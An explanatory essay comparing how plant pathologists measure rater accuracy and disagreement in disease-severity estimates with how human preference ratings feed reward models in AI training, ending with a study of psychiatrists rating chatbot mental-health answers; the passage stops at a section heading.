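# Rater disagreement among plant pathologists and what it implies for human feedback in AI training

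## How plant disease is rated and how human ratings train AI

Phytopathometry is the measurement of plant disease and the study of how well people and instruments measure it. One of its central quantities is disease severity, the share of a leaf, fruit or other plant surface that shows disease, usually given as a percentage. For example, a plant pathologist might look at a wheat leaf speckled with rust and estimate that the rust covers 15 percent of it. AI developers also collect human judgements, and in specialist subjects the best judges are experts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers use those judgements to train the model to give answers that people rate highly.

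Rating plant disease and rating AI outputs both turn expert perception into numbers that other people and systems use as fact. Plant pathologists who study raters routinely check those numbers against a measurement of the leaf. Developers who train AI on human preferences seldom have such a measurement and mostly compare raters with each other.

### Rating a diseased plant

Severity differs from incidence, which is a count. If 40 leaves in 100 have at least one spot, incidence is 40 percent, even if the spots cover only 2 percent of the leaf area. Some diseases are not suited to a percentage of area. Cassava mosaic disease, for example, changes the look of the whole plant, so pathologists grade it by description.

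Estimating disease severity by eye is still the most common method, both in the field and in controlled environments, despite the software now available, according to *Standard Area Diagrams for Aiding Severity Estimation* (Del Ponte, Pethybridge and colleagues, 2017). Speed is a large part of the reason. *Methods of Appraising Intensity and Destructiveness of Cereal Rusts* (Chester, 1944) reports that American workers in the 1940s were used to appraising hundreds of cereal varieties within a few hours. A more careful Russian procedure, also by eye, took 12 minutes per variety. Cameras are fast too, but leaves in a field overlap, curl, shine and throw shadows, so software that separates diseased from healthy tissue well on a flat leaf under a lamp often does worse outdoors.

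Researchers, growers and breeders all use severity estimates. A fungicide trial compares average severity on sprayed and unsprayed plots. Agronomists compare severity with the harvest to work out how much a disease reduces yield, and some growers spray once severity passes a threshold. *A phytopathometry glossary for the twenty-first century*, by Bock, Pethybridge and colleagues, also lists breeding for disease resistance among the uses. The wheat and maize research centre CIMMYT (2011) explains how this works for wheat in a manual on rusts. A field worker records a severity and a letter code for how the plant reacts to the fungus, then multiplies the severity by a constant for that reaction (1.0 for a susceptible plant, 0.4 for a moderately resistant one). A susceptible plant with a severity of 60 gets a coefficient of 60, and a moderately resistant plant with a severity of 10 gets a coefficient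 of 4. The coefficient makes it easy to rank plants and to compare one nursery with another. But if one worker records a severity of 40 where another would have recorded 30, a susceptible line's coefficient rises by ten points, and a breeder who sees only the coefficient can't tell that the difference came from the rater.

Researchers check such readings against the actual value, which is the severity found by measuring the specimen. They usually do this with image analysis. A technician scans or photographs the leaf, and software sorts its pixels into diseased and healthy. If the leaf fills 400,000 pixels and 48,000 of them are diseased, the severity is 12 percent. Of the 105 studies that Del Ponte and colleagues reviewed, 103 reported how actual severity was measured, and 82 of those used digitised images. Others used a leaf area meter or graph paper, or weighed the diseased tissue against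 the whole leaf. All these methods require some judgement, since an operator still has to decide where the edge of a faint yellow spot lies. But the operator decides slowly, on one specimen, and a colleague can repeat the process.

For decades, plant pathologists assumed that diagrams and scales made estimates accurate, and they added that check only gradually. In 1892 Nathan Cobb, in Australia, published what Chester thought was the first set of diagrams for judging cereal rust: five pictures of rusted leaves labeled 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent. In 1896 Eriksson and Henning used four verbal grades running from "trace" to "abundant". Russian pathologists later objected to such scales because "abundant" meant one thing where rust was common and another where it was rare. Around 1970 some pathologists began to test the raters. Jürgen Kranz, a German plant disease epidemiologist, had 200 people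 estimate severity on 25 model leaves and recorded how widely their answers ranged. *Disease Assessment Terms and Concepts* (Nutter, Teng and Shokes, 1991) later set out a shared vocabulary. Pathologists did not formally test the diagrams until the early 1990s. The first evidence that diagrams helped came from studies comparing estimates made with and without them, which Del Ponte and colleagues date to about 2000, more than a century after Cobb published his.

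### Accuracy, precision, bias and reliability

Accuracy is closeness to the actual value. Precision is how little a rater's estimates scatter, whatever their average error. Bias is error in a consistent direction, either by a constant amount or by an amount that grows in proportion to disease severity.

Reliability is how closely ratings of the same items agree with each other, whether or not they match the actual value. Intra-rater reliability is the agreement among one rater's repeated ratings, and inter-rater reliability is the agreement among different raters' ratings.

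| Leaf | Measured severity | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Third | 20% | 40% | 41% | 39% |

The three raters never differ by more than two points, so their inter-rater reliability is high. If each of them writes nearly the same numbers next week, their intra-rater reliability is high as well. They are precise, but they are wrong about every leaf by a factor of about two, which is proportional bias. A rater who wrote 15, 20 and 30 would show constant bias, of ten points. Averaging the three raters does not remove the bias, because they all err in the same direction. Pathologists now often summarise such data with Lin's concordance coefficient, a measure of agreement with the actual value that falls with either scatter or bias.

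Raters who use Cobb's rust diagrams can agree on a number that is not the percentage of leaf area covered. In his heaviest picture, rust pustules cover 37 percent of the leaf. Cobb labelled this 50, and the American version of the scale, published in 1922, labelled it 100. On the version in the CIMMYT manual, a score of 50 means that pustules cover 18.5 percent of the surface. Rust can occupy only about a third of the tissue, so 100 stands for the most rust a leaf can have. Two trained raters who both write 50 are both correct by the scale, but someone who later reads that 50 as half the leaf overestimates the rusted area by a factor of 2.7, and the raters' agreement would not reveal the error.

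### Turning judgements into a reward signal

Reinforcement learning uses scores to adjust an AI model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. It needs a score for every output the model tries, often many thousands, which is more than any group of experts can supply. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human judgements and build a system to score the rest.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how RLHF does this in three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. The developer then collects human preferences and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that outputs a score. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable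 rewards alongside RLHF. In this method, a program checks the output directly, for instance by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

The most common form of judgement is the preference comparison. A rater reads a question and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model is usually itself a language model, altered so that it gives a single number r for each answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links those numbers to the rater's choice:

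P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.1 and B at 1.0. Then d is 1.1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.75 that a rater will prefer A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.29 if the rater picks A and 1.39 if the rater picks B. Each pick of A widens the gap between the two scores, and each pick of B narrows it three times as strongly. If three raters in four pick A, these changes cancel out and the gap stays at 1.1.

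The gap between two scores reflects how raters split, so a mistake they all share widens it just as a sound judgement would. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Only the difference between scores counts, so 102.1 and 101.0 would give the same 0.75. A severity of 15 percent refers to a share of the leaf's area, but a reward of 2.1 has meaning only relative to other scores. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

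Raters can also score each answer separately, which is much more like rating a leaf. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course both rate single responses from 1 to 5 and choose between paired responses, using the same material. To compare the two methods, they subtracted one response's rating from the other's, so that a 4 and a 2 became a preference for the first response. A developer can convert scores into preferences this way or train a model to predict the scores themselves.

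The third route is a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, a language model marks each criterion as pass or fail, and the reward is the fraction passed. For example, a rubric for a question about spots on tomato leaves might have four criteria: the answer names the likely fungus, mentions a bacterial disease that looks similar, recommends a laboratory test, and does not recommend a banned pesticide. An answer that meets only the first three earns 0.75. Many rubrics weight their criteria, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form as the sum of each criterion's score times its weight. If the pesticide criterion carries half of the total weight, the same answer earns 0.5.

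When training uses a rubric, experts apply their judgement earlier, by choosing the criteria and weights, and a model does the grading. Some rubrics involve experts less directly. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for questions in medicine and science. The models worked from reference answers and sorted the items into essential, important, optional and pitfall. *Autorubric* (2026) relied more on people. Its training run used 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts, and a Google model as the grader. The average rubric score on prompts set aside from training rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but showing how much the answers had improved for readers would take a separate test with other judges.

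### What "ground truth" means

People who measure crops from aircraft or satellites use "ground truth" almost literally, to mean the value someone found on the ground. In machine learning, the term is looser and has two uses that are easy to confuse.

A model learns to reproduce its training labels, whatever their source and whether or not they are correct. The developer then uses test labels to judge whether the model's output is right. Errors in the training labels do limited harm if the test labels are sound, because testing will reveal them. If the same raters produced both sets, however, a model will score better by copying their errors. Suppose an engineer trains a camera system on estimates from the three raters in the table above and then tests it on the same raters' estimates of new leaves. The system will score very well even though it reports double the actual severity for every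 leaf. Scanning a few dozen of those leaves would reveal the fault.

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. If the model gives the preferred answer a higher score in 700 of 1,000 such comparisons, its accuracy is 70 percent. This accuracy measures how well the model predicts raters' choices, not how close its scores are to an actual value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise notes that the reward model approximates human preferences, while the ground-truth reward is unobserved. Adding more raters doesn't reveal the ground-truth reward, because pooling gives a single score that depends on whose comparisons the developer sampled and how the training combined them.

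The two fields therefore check their raters differently. In the review by Del Ponte and colleagues, 96 of the 105 studies tested raters' estimates against measured severities. Those studies set out to develop a rating aid, so the figure overstates how often people check estimates in ordinary work. A breeder walking a nursery does not scan every leaf, but could scan a sample at any time. Dsouza and Kovatchev, by contrast, describe the quality of a response as latent, meaning that nobody can measure it directly, and they judged the quality of their data by how well the annotators agreed. Whether an AI's answer has a true score depends on the kind of question. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers have a standard independent of the raters, and they often train on it without using raters.

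## How far expert raters err and disagree

The most familiar way to compare a rater's estimates with the actual values is the correlation coefficient, r. It equals 1 when the estimates, plotted against the actual values, form a straight upward line. Rater 1 in the earlier example doubled every severity and still has an r of 1, so anyone who looked only at r would think that rater's estimates were perfect.

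Medical researchers made the same mistake for years when they compared instruments. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) tested two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. They used both on 17 people, whose readings ran from about 180 to 660 litres per minute, and found a correlation of 0.94. They then calculated the mean difference between the two meters, plus and minus two standard deviations (SD, the usual measure of how widely numbers spread around their mean), and called these bounds the limits of agreement. The smaller meter could read 80 litres per minute below the larger one or 76 above it, which they judged unacceptable for treating patients.

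### Lin's coefficient

Lin introduced the concordance coefficient in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). On a graph of a rater's estimate Y against each specimen's actual value X, a perfect rater's points all fall on the 45-degree line through the origin, where Y equals X. The average of (X − Y)² shows how far the points stray from that line, and *Maximum Agreement Linear Predictors* (2023) points out that it is twice their average squared distance from the line.

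An average squared error of 50 might be good or bad, depending on the specimens. Lin therefore divided it by the error the rater would make with the same mean and the same spread of estimates but no relation to the actual values. Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, gives the definition, which in words is:

Lin's coefficient = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error if X and Y were uncorrelated)

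Suppose the actual values have mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimates have mean M and standard deviation S. The average squared error then works out as:

average of (X − Y)² = s² + S² + (M − m)² − 2rsS

If X and Y are uncorrelated, r is 0 and the last term disappears. Putting both versions into the definition gives:

Lin's coefficient = 2rsS / (s² + S² + (M − m)²)

Dividing the top and bottom by sS splits this into two factors:

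Lin's coefficient = r × Cb, where Cb = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

Here v is S/s, the ratio of the two standard deviations, and u is (M − m)/√(sS), the rater's average error scaled by the spread of the numbers. The correlation r measures precision. Cb, the bias correction, equals 1 only if the estimates have the same mean and spread as the actual values, and it falls as the difference in either one grows.

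For rater 1, who doubled every severity, v is 2 and u² is about 1.17, so Cb is 0.55. For the rater who added ten points to each leaf's severity, v is 1 and u² is about 1.71, so Cb is 0.54. Both raters have a perfect r, so Lin's coefficient equals Cb for each of them, which is little more than half its value for perfect agreement.

### Experienced raters and pecan scab

Pecan scab is a fungal disease that leaves dark spots on the husk around the nut. Bock, Wood and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Horsfall-Barratt Category Size on the Accuracy and Reliability*, used two sets of 38 images of diseased husk segments. Image analysis had put the actual severities at between 1 and about 70 percent. Five people aged 48 to 63, each with more than 15 years of assessing disease and pest damage on plants, rated both sets. Five novices aged 17 to 19 rated the first set and another five rated the second.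 None of the novices had ever assessed disease severity. Everyone received the same spoken instructions and a sheet showing the symptoms, then estimated each severity to the nearest percent. (They later rated the same images on a 12-class scale, but the figures here come from the percentage estimates.)

In the first set, 17 images had actual severities between 6 and 25 percent, with a mean of 13.0 and a standard deviation of 4.6. The five experienced raters' average severity estimates for those images were 8.9, 15.6, 18.1, 18.3 and 29.7 percent, so the highest was more than three times the lowest.

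Rater 12 had the highest average estimate, 16.7 points above the actual average, and a standard deviation of 9.6. So v is 9.6/4.6, or 2.09, and u² is 16.7² / (4.6 × 9.6), or 6.32. Cb is then 2/8.88, about 0.23. Even if rater 12 had ranked all 17 images in perfect order, agreement with the actual values could not have exceeded 0.23. Rater 11 had the lowest average, 8.9, which was 4.1 points too low, but the standard deviation of 4.9 was almost right. Rater 11's Cb is about 0.73.

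Nearly all of rater 12's inaccuracy comes from the average error, and subtracting 16.7 points from every estimate would raise Cb to 0.78. But the second set of images suggests that measuring each expert's bias once and correcting for it afterwards would have failed. The same five people rated that set, and its images in the 6 to 25 percent range had almost the same actual mean, 12.9. None of the five averaged more than 16.2, so subtracting 16.7 points from rater 12's estimates would have produced an average severity below zero. Seventeen images per set is not many, but an error that large in one sitting and mostly gone in another isn't a fixed trait of the person. A developer who estimates an expert's strictness from one batch of AI answers and applies the correction to the next would be taking the same risk.

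Long experience did not guarantee low bias either. One novice averaged 14.8 on the first set's images in this range, with a Cb of 0.91, higher than any of the five experts'.

### Agreement depends on how much the items differ

Bock and colleagues calculated the coefficients separately for lightly, moderately and heavily diseased fruit. The table lists the experienced raters' average coefficients for the first set of images, then for the second.

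| Actual severity | Images in each set | SD of actual values | Precision r | Bias correction Cb | Lin's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6% | 13 | 1.5, 1.3 | 0.71, 0.52 | 0.39, 0.56 | 0.27, 0.28 |
| 6 to 25% | 17 | 4.6, 5.5 | 0.67, 0.69 | 0.59, 0.83 | 0.42, 0.57 |
| 25 to 75% | 8 | 13.8, 15.3 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.81, 0.88 | 0.70, 0.78 |

The agreement coefficient was lowest on the lightly diseased fruit, at about 0.28, and highest on the heavily diseased fruit, at 0.70 to 0.78. But the errors were also larger on the heavily diseased fruit. A curve that Bock and colleagues fitted to the experienced raters' errors gives an average error of about 3 percentage points on a fruit with 3 percent scab and about 10 points on a fruit with 50 percent.

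As the column of standard deviations shows, the lightly diseased fruits differed by only a point or two, so an error of three points was enough to scramble their order. The heavily diseased fruits differed by much more, so an error of ten points left most of them in roughly the right order. Statisticians call this range restriction. A coefficient of agreement or correlation falls when the items are more alike, even if the rater is no worse.

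A simple case shows how strong the effect is. Take an imaginary rater with no bias at all, whose estimates equal the actual value plus a random error with standard deviation e. The formula for Lin's coefficient then reduces to:

Lin's coefficient = 2s² / (2s² + e²)

The coefficient is 0.33 when s is 1.5 and e is 3, as on lightly diseased fruit, and 0.79 when s is 13.8 and e is 10. The real raters' coefficients were close to these, even though the imaginary rater has no bias.

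On the lightly diseased fruit in the first set, the real raters overestimated disease and spread their estimates too widely. Their precision was a respectable 0.71, so their low agreement came mostly from a Cb of 0.39. Cb also depends on the spread of the items, because u expresses the average error relative to that spread. Pooled over all 38 images, Rater 12's estimates have a mean of 31.2 and a standard deviation of 21.4, against actual values of 16.8 and 17.5, which gives a Cb of about 0.77. Cb is the upper limit on agreement, and for the same rater it is only 0.23 on the 17 moderately diseased fruits within that set.

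Bock and colleagues correctly attribute the low coefficients in their data to relative error, which is largest on lightly diseased fruit because an error of three percentage points there is as large as the disease itself. The more general cause is that the items differ little in severity. If 20 fruits all had between 49 and 51 percent scab, a rater who missed by ten points would have a small relative error but a coefficient close to zero.

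Bland and Altman's data on breathing meters show the same thing with plain correlation. For all 17 people, r was 0.94. It was 0.88 for those with readings under 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for those with higher readings. They wrote that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agreed less well in each half of the group than in the whole.

Bock and colleagues recommend testing raters across the full range of disease severity, because otherwise errors at low severity can dominate the result. They also note that plant disease is often between 0 and 10 percent. A breeder choosing among lightly infected plants would learn little from a coefficient that mostly reflects how easily raters can tell a clean fruit from a black one. A better test for that breeder uses lightly infected plants and reports errors in percentage points alongside the coefficient, as limits of agreement do, because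 adding easier specimens doesn't by itself change the size of those errors.

### Comparing AI answers of nearly equal quality

Two answers from the same capable language model may differ very little in quality, so a rater choosing between them faces the same difficulty as the breeder with lightly infected plants. Suppose each answer has a true quality between 0 and 100, and an expert's judgement of each answer carries a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The expert picks the better answer 98 percent of the time if the two are 30 points apart, but only 58 percent of the time if they are 3 points apart, despite being equally skilled in both cases.

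Agreement figures from two preference datasets are comparable only if the pairs are about equally hard. A developer can get high agreement by pairing excellent answers with terrible ones. As a language model improves and produces fewer weak answers, its raters may agree less often even if they judge as well as before.

With pecans, a researcher can use the standard deviation of the actual severities to see how much a lack of variation among the fruit lowered the coefficient. Nobody can do that for the quality of essays or medical advice. When two experts disagree about which of two such answers is better, we can't tell from the disagreement alone whether one of them was careless or the answers were about equally good.

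Random errors on close pairs do limited harm if enough people rate each pair. A split of 58 to 42 leads the reward model to score the two answers only slightly apart, which is correct for a close pair. A shared bias is more dangerous, because even a slight one can decide which answer wins when the pair is close.

### Errors that many raters share

Plant pathologists have found several errors that recur from one disease to another. The most consistent is overestimation when there is little disease. In the pecan study, 17 of the 20 average estimates for the lightly diseased fruit were above the measured mean. (The 20 averages come from 15 people, since the experts rated both sets.)

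In *Illusions in Visual Assessment of Stagonospora Leaf Spot of Orchardgrass* (Sherwood, Berg and colleagues, 1983), ten experienced scorers estimated the spotted area on grass leaves, and could match each leaf against published diagrams. The researchers measured the actual areas by cutting up paper copies of photographs and weighing them. Nine of the ten usually overestimated, and where the spotted area was smallest their estimates were often two or three times too high.

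When two leaves had the same total spotted area, scorers usually gave the higher figure to the leaf with more and smaller spots. For five of the ten scorers, overestimation rose in proportion to the number of spots. This is probably because many scattered spots draw more attention than one large patch, and people partly judge the number of spots when they mean to judge the area they cover.

Preference comparisons would remove only some of these errors. A rater who adds ten points to every fruit still ranks any two fruits correctly, so a constant bias cancels out, and on this count even rater 12 might have done well. The effect of spot number does not cancel when it differs between the two leaves. If one leaf has 9 percent of its area in forty specks and another has 10 percent in two blotches, a rater may well choose the wrong one as more diseased, and a second rater with the same habit will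 agree. A labeller who rewards confident answers even when they are wrong makes the same kind of error, because confidence, like spot number, is easy to see and differs between the two answers.

Raters also favour round numbers. In *From visual estimates to fully automated sensor-based measurements of plant disease severity*, Bock, Barbedo and colleagues report that raters consistently prefer multiples of 5, and especially of 10, once severity passes about 10 percent. Pathologists call these preferred values knots. In one study of citrus canker, a bacterial disease, raters were willing to use single percentage points up to 20 percent and then moved to 25, 30, 35 and 40. Rounding changes the estimate for any one leaf by at most a few points. But it gives leaves with 28 and 32 percent severity the same score of 30, and it makes two raters who both write 30 seem to agree more closely than their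 unrounded estimates would.

In absolute terms, estimates of disease severity vary most in the middle of the scale. In Kranz's 1970 test with model leaves, the standard deviations were largest from a little under 20 percent severity to somewhere above 50. Later studies of citrus canker and soybean rust found a similar pattern. Part of the reason must be that nobody can estimate less than 0 percent on a nearly clean leaf or more than 100 percent on a dead one, while raters can err in both directions on a half-diseased leaf.

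Simko and Hayes (2018), in *Accuracy, reliability, and timing of visual evaluations of decay in fresh-cut lettuce*, found much the same with bagged salad. Nine raters each scored 90 bags twice, from 0 for fresh to 10 for fully decayed. The researchers calculated limits of agreement from the differences between each rating and the average of the other raters. About 5 percent of ratings should fall outside such limits, and 5.3 percent did, mostly for bags in the middle of the scale. Because each rating was compared with the other raters' average, the study shows where raters disagreed but not where they were all wrong.

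A trial of a weak fungicide on badly diseased plants needs more specimens or more ratings to average out the scatter in the middle of the range. Averaging does not remove the overestimation at the low end, because raters share it, so a survey of a newly arrived disease needs a check against measured leaves.

### High reliability alongside these errors

Raters look much better in studies of reliability. In *Assessing the Accuracy, Intra-rater Repeatability, and Inter-rater Reliability of Disease Assessment Systems* (1993), Nutter, Gleason and colleagues asked four people to estimate the severity of dollar spot, a disease of turf grass, and to do it again 24 hours later. Each person's second set of estimates accounted for between 83.4 and 93.1 percent of the variation in the first (correlations of roughly 0.91 to 0.96), so all four were consistent by that measure.

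The researchers then plotted one rater's estimates against the other's for each of the six pairs of raters. If two raters use the percentage scale in the same way, the line through the points has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. All six slopes differed significantly from 1, and two of the intercepts differed from 0. Each rater was consistently using their own version of the scale, and the gap between any two raters changed with the amount of disease. By contrast, different people got matching results with an instrument that measured reflected light, and its repeat readings accounted for at least 98.7 percent of the variation in the first ones.

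In a 2003 study, Nita, Ellis and Madden found that estimates of leaf blight on strawberries were highly reliable both within and between raters. Six people rated leaflets in five repetitions over two years, and most correlations between one rater's repeated estimates, or between two raters' estimates of the same leaflets, were above 0.85. The estimates agreed somewhat less closely with the actual severity. Simko and Hayes collected figures from several such studies and put the average correlation between a rater's repeated estimates at 0.95 and the accuracy, measured by Lin's coefficient, at 0.86. Part of that gap arises because Lin's coefficient accounts for bias, which a correlation ignores. But in two other studies they cite, of pecan scab and of bacterial spot on peaches, accuracy was also a little below intra-rater reliability.

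*The reliability of visual estimates of disease severity on cereal leaves* found raters even less consistent. It compared estimates for two wheat diseases and for ageing leaves with measurements from tracings. The estimates scattered widely, varied considerably over short periods, and were still substantially wrong after averaging. Range restriction probably explains some of the difference between studies here too. The lettuce bags, for example, ranged from fresh to completely rotten, so almost any attentive rater would look reliable.

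In AI training, having an expert rate the same answers twice can expose unreliable ratings, but it can't show that consistent ratings are correct, because the expert may make the same errors both times. Bland and Altman noted that poor repeatability limits how well a method can agree with anything else, so if the two sets of ratings disagree, the expert's judgements can't be close to any standard.

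### How accurate is accurate enough

As a rough benchmark, plant pathologists consider a rater accurate if their Lin's coefficient is 0.90 or more. Bock and colleagues, in their review of visual and automated methods, describe agreement above 0.90 over the full 0 to 100 percent range as excellent. Raters often reach 0.90 when they have standard area diagrams, which are pictures of specimens with measured severities, but are often below 0.85 without them. Hardly any raters stay above 0.95.

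Other people who work with measurements set stricter standards. MedCalc, a statistics program, uses labels that McBride proposed in 2005 for interpreting the coefficient. A value below 0.90 is poor, 0.90 to 0.95 is moderate, 0.95 to 0.99 is substantial, and above 0.99 is almost perfect. The pathologists' accurate rater would just qualify as moderate. McBride's labels may suit two laboratory instruments that measure the same sample, but they would put nearly everyone who rates leaves by eye in the bottom two classes, which would give a researcher little help in choosing between raters.

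Range restriction makes any single cut-off hard to defend. In the pecan study, the experienced raters' figures were all below 0.90, and ran from 0.27 to 0.78 depending on which of three ranges of severity the researchers counted fruits from. A test organiser could move a rater across the 0.90 cut-off by changing the specimens.

Some pathologists have set tolerances in percentage points instead. In one version, an estimate is acceptable if it is between 7.5 and 12.5 percent for a leaf with 10 percent disease, or between 25 and 35 percent for a leaf with 30 percent. Adding easier leaves to the test doesn't loosen these limits. Someone still has to decide how wide they should be, and Bland and Altman advised doing so before collecting the data, by asking how large an error would change what a doctor does for the patient. A breeder can do the same by working out how many percentage points of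 severity separate the plants worth keeping from the rest.

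## Deciding whether there is a true value to estimate

A tolerance in percentage points makes sense only if there is a correct percentage. A rusted leaf has one, but many of the qualities that AI developers ask experts to rate may not. Developers need to know whether a quality has a correct value before they collect ratings. If it does, and two experts give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Otherwise, both may be right by their own standards, and "correcting" one of them discards a legitimate opinion.

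### Values available now, later or not at all

A developer can measure some qualities immediately. If a language model writes a function that sorts dates, a program can run it on a hundred lists and count the correct results. The tests may miss a fault, but anyone who runs them gets the same count, and a rater who approves a function that fails the tests has made a mistake.

Other true values exist but can be learned only later or with extra work. Nobody can check in May whether an expert was right to give a drought in August a 70 percent chance. The outcome is known by autumn, and if the expert's forecasts are well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events should have happened over several hundred forecasts of 70 percent. A dermatologist's opinion of a photographed mole can be checked with a biopsy.

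For other qualities, informed people disagree about what counts as good. Suppose a grieving user writes to a chatbot late at night. One therapist wants the chatbot to keep listening, and another wants it to direct the user to a person. They may agree on every fact about the conversation and still prefer different replies.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort labelling tasks by how far raters must draw on their own beliefs, from counting how often a name appears in a document to judging whether a remark is sexist. They advise developers to remove disagreement from the counting task as noise and keep it in the judging task as signal. Their scale doesn't account for how expensive or slow it can be to check an answer. Forecasting a drought, for example, takes a great deal of personal judgement, but the forecast eventually turns out right or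 wrong.

A single AI answer can have some qualities with a true value and others that may have none. In a reply about a medicine, a pharmacist can look up the dose, a later blood test can confirm the diagnosis, and two good doctors may disagree about how bluntly to give bad news. It is therefore better to ask separately for each criterion whether a true value exists than to ask once for the whole task.

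### Leaves, roots and whole plants

Even the diseased area of a leaf depends on a definition. The scanned leaf described earlier had 48,000 diseased pixels out of 400,000. Many leaf diseases surround each dead spot with a yellow halo. If the halos cover another 20,000 pixels, the severity is 12 percent without them and 17 percent with them. The software can count either way, so a person has to choose. Two raters who chose differently would disagree by five points on this leaf, and would do so again next week. One sentence in the instructions about whether to count halos would end the disagreement, but it might look like a deep difference of approach until someone asked the raters what they were counting.

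In 1992, O'Brien and van Bruggen compared three scales for rating corky root, a disease of lettuce. The "actual" values in their comparison were expert estimates made by eye. A true value existed, since a technician could have washed and scanned each root and traced the diseased part, though this would have been slow. Experts may share the errors of the people they are checking. Raters in another study overestimated disease on simulated roots. If the lettuce experts did the same, a rater who overestimated as they did would have looked accurate, and one who gave the true figure would have looked biased. An AI developer takes the same risk by treating senior doctors' consensus as the correct answers for diagnoses that a laboratory test could settle.

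Diseases that pathologists grade by description, such as cassava mosaic and citrus greening, have no area to measure. The grades are ordered, but nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Two pathologists may also differ because one gives more weight to twisted leaves and the other to stunted growth. Experts rating a chatbot differ in much the same way when one values warmth and another values caution. Pathologists can test which weighting better predicts the harvest, because growers agree that the harvest matters. Raters of AI advice would first have to agree on which outcome matters, and someone would then have to follow users to measure it.

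### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts share a standard for mental health advice. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten risks such as encouraging suicide or reinforcing a delusion. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models answered every message, giving 360 answers.

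Three certified psychiatrists rated each answer on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). They had a written description of every score and did not know which model had produced which answer. Beforehand they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then rated all 360 answers alone and gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

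The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items. It splits the variance of the ratings (the square of their standard deviation) into three parts:

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V(items) reflects how much the answers differ in the quality that the raters jointly perceive. V(raters) reflects differences in rater strictness. V(rest) is everything else, including slips and a rater's particular view of one answer. If the three parts are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the ICC is 0.3. If the raters always agree and the answers differ, the ICC is 1.

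This formula doesn't use the actual values, so the ICC measures inter-rater reliability, not accuracy. The three raters who reported twice the actual severity for every leaf would have an ICC close to 1. Range restriction also affects the ICC, because V(items) shrinks when the items are alike.

| Factor | ICC | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
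| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

A common guideline calls an ICC below 0.40 poor, and all eight were well below that. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores divides V(raters) and V(rest) by three, but this raises the ICC for boundaries only to 0.223. By the same formula, it would take 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75, where the guideline's "excellent" begins, and their average would be repeatable but still an average of opinions.

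Jafari and colleagues also measured the average distance of each answer's three scores from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. Disagreement averaged 0.598 for answers about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations averaged 0.602, slightly higher than those about suicidal thoughts, but the six answers with the widest disagreement all concerned suicide or self-harm. The difference between the suicide and ADHD averages is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022), but it is small, at 0.14 of a point.

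In the interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive people away. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot see. On boundaries, Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help, while Rater C gave high marks only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4.

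Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies and that better calibration could not resolve it.

### Error to reduce or information to keep

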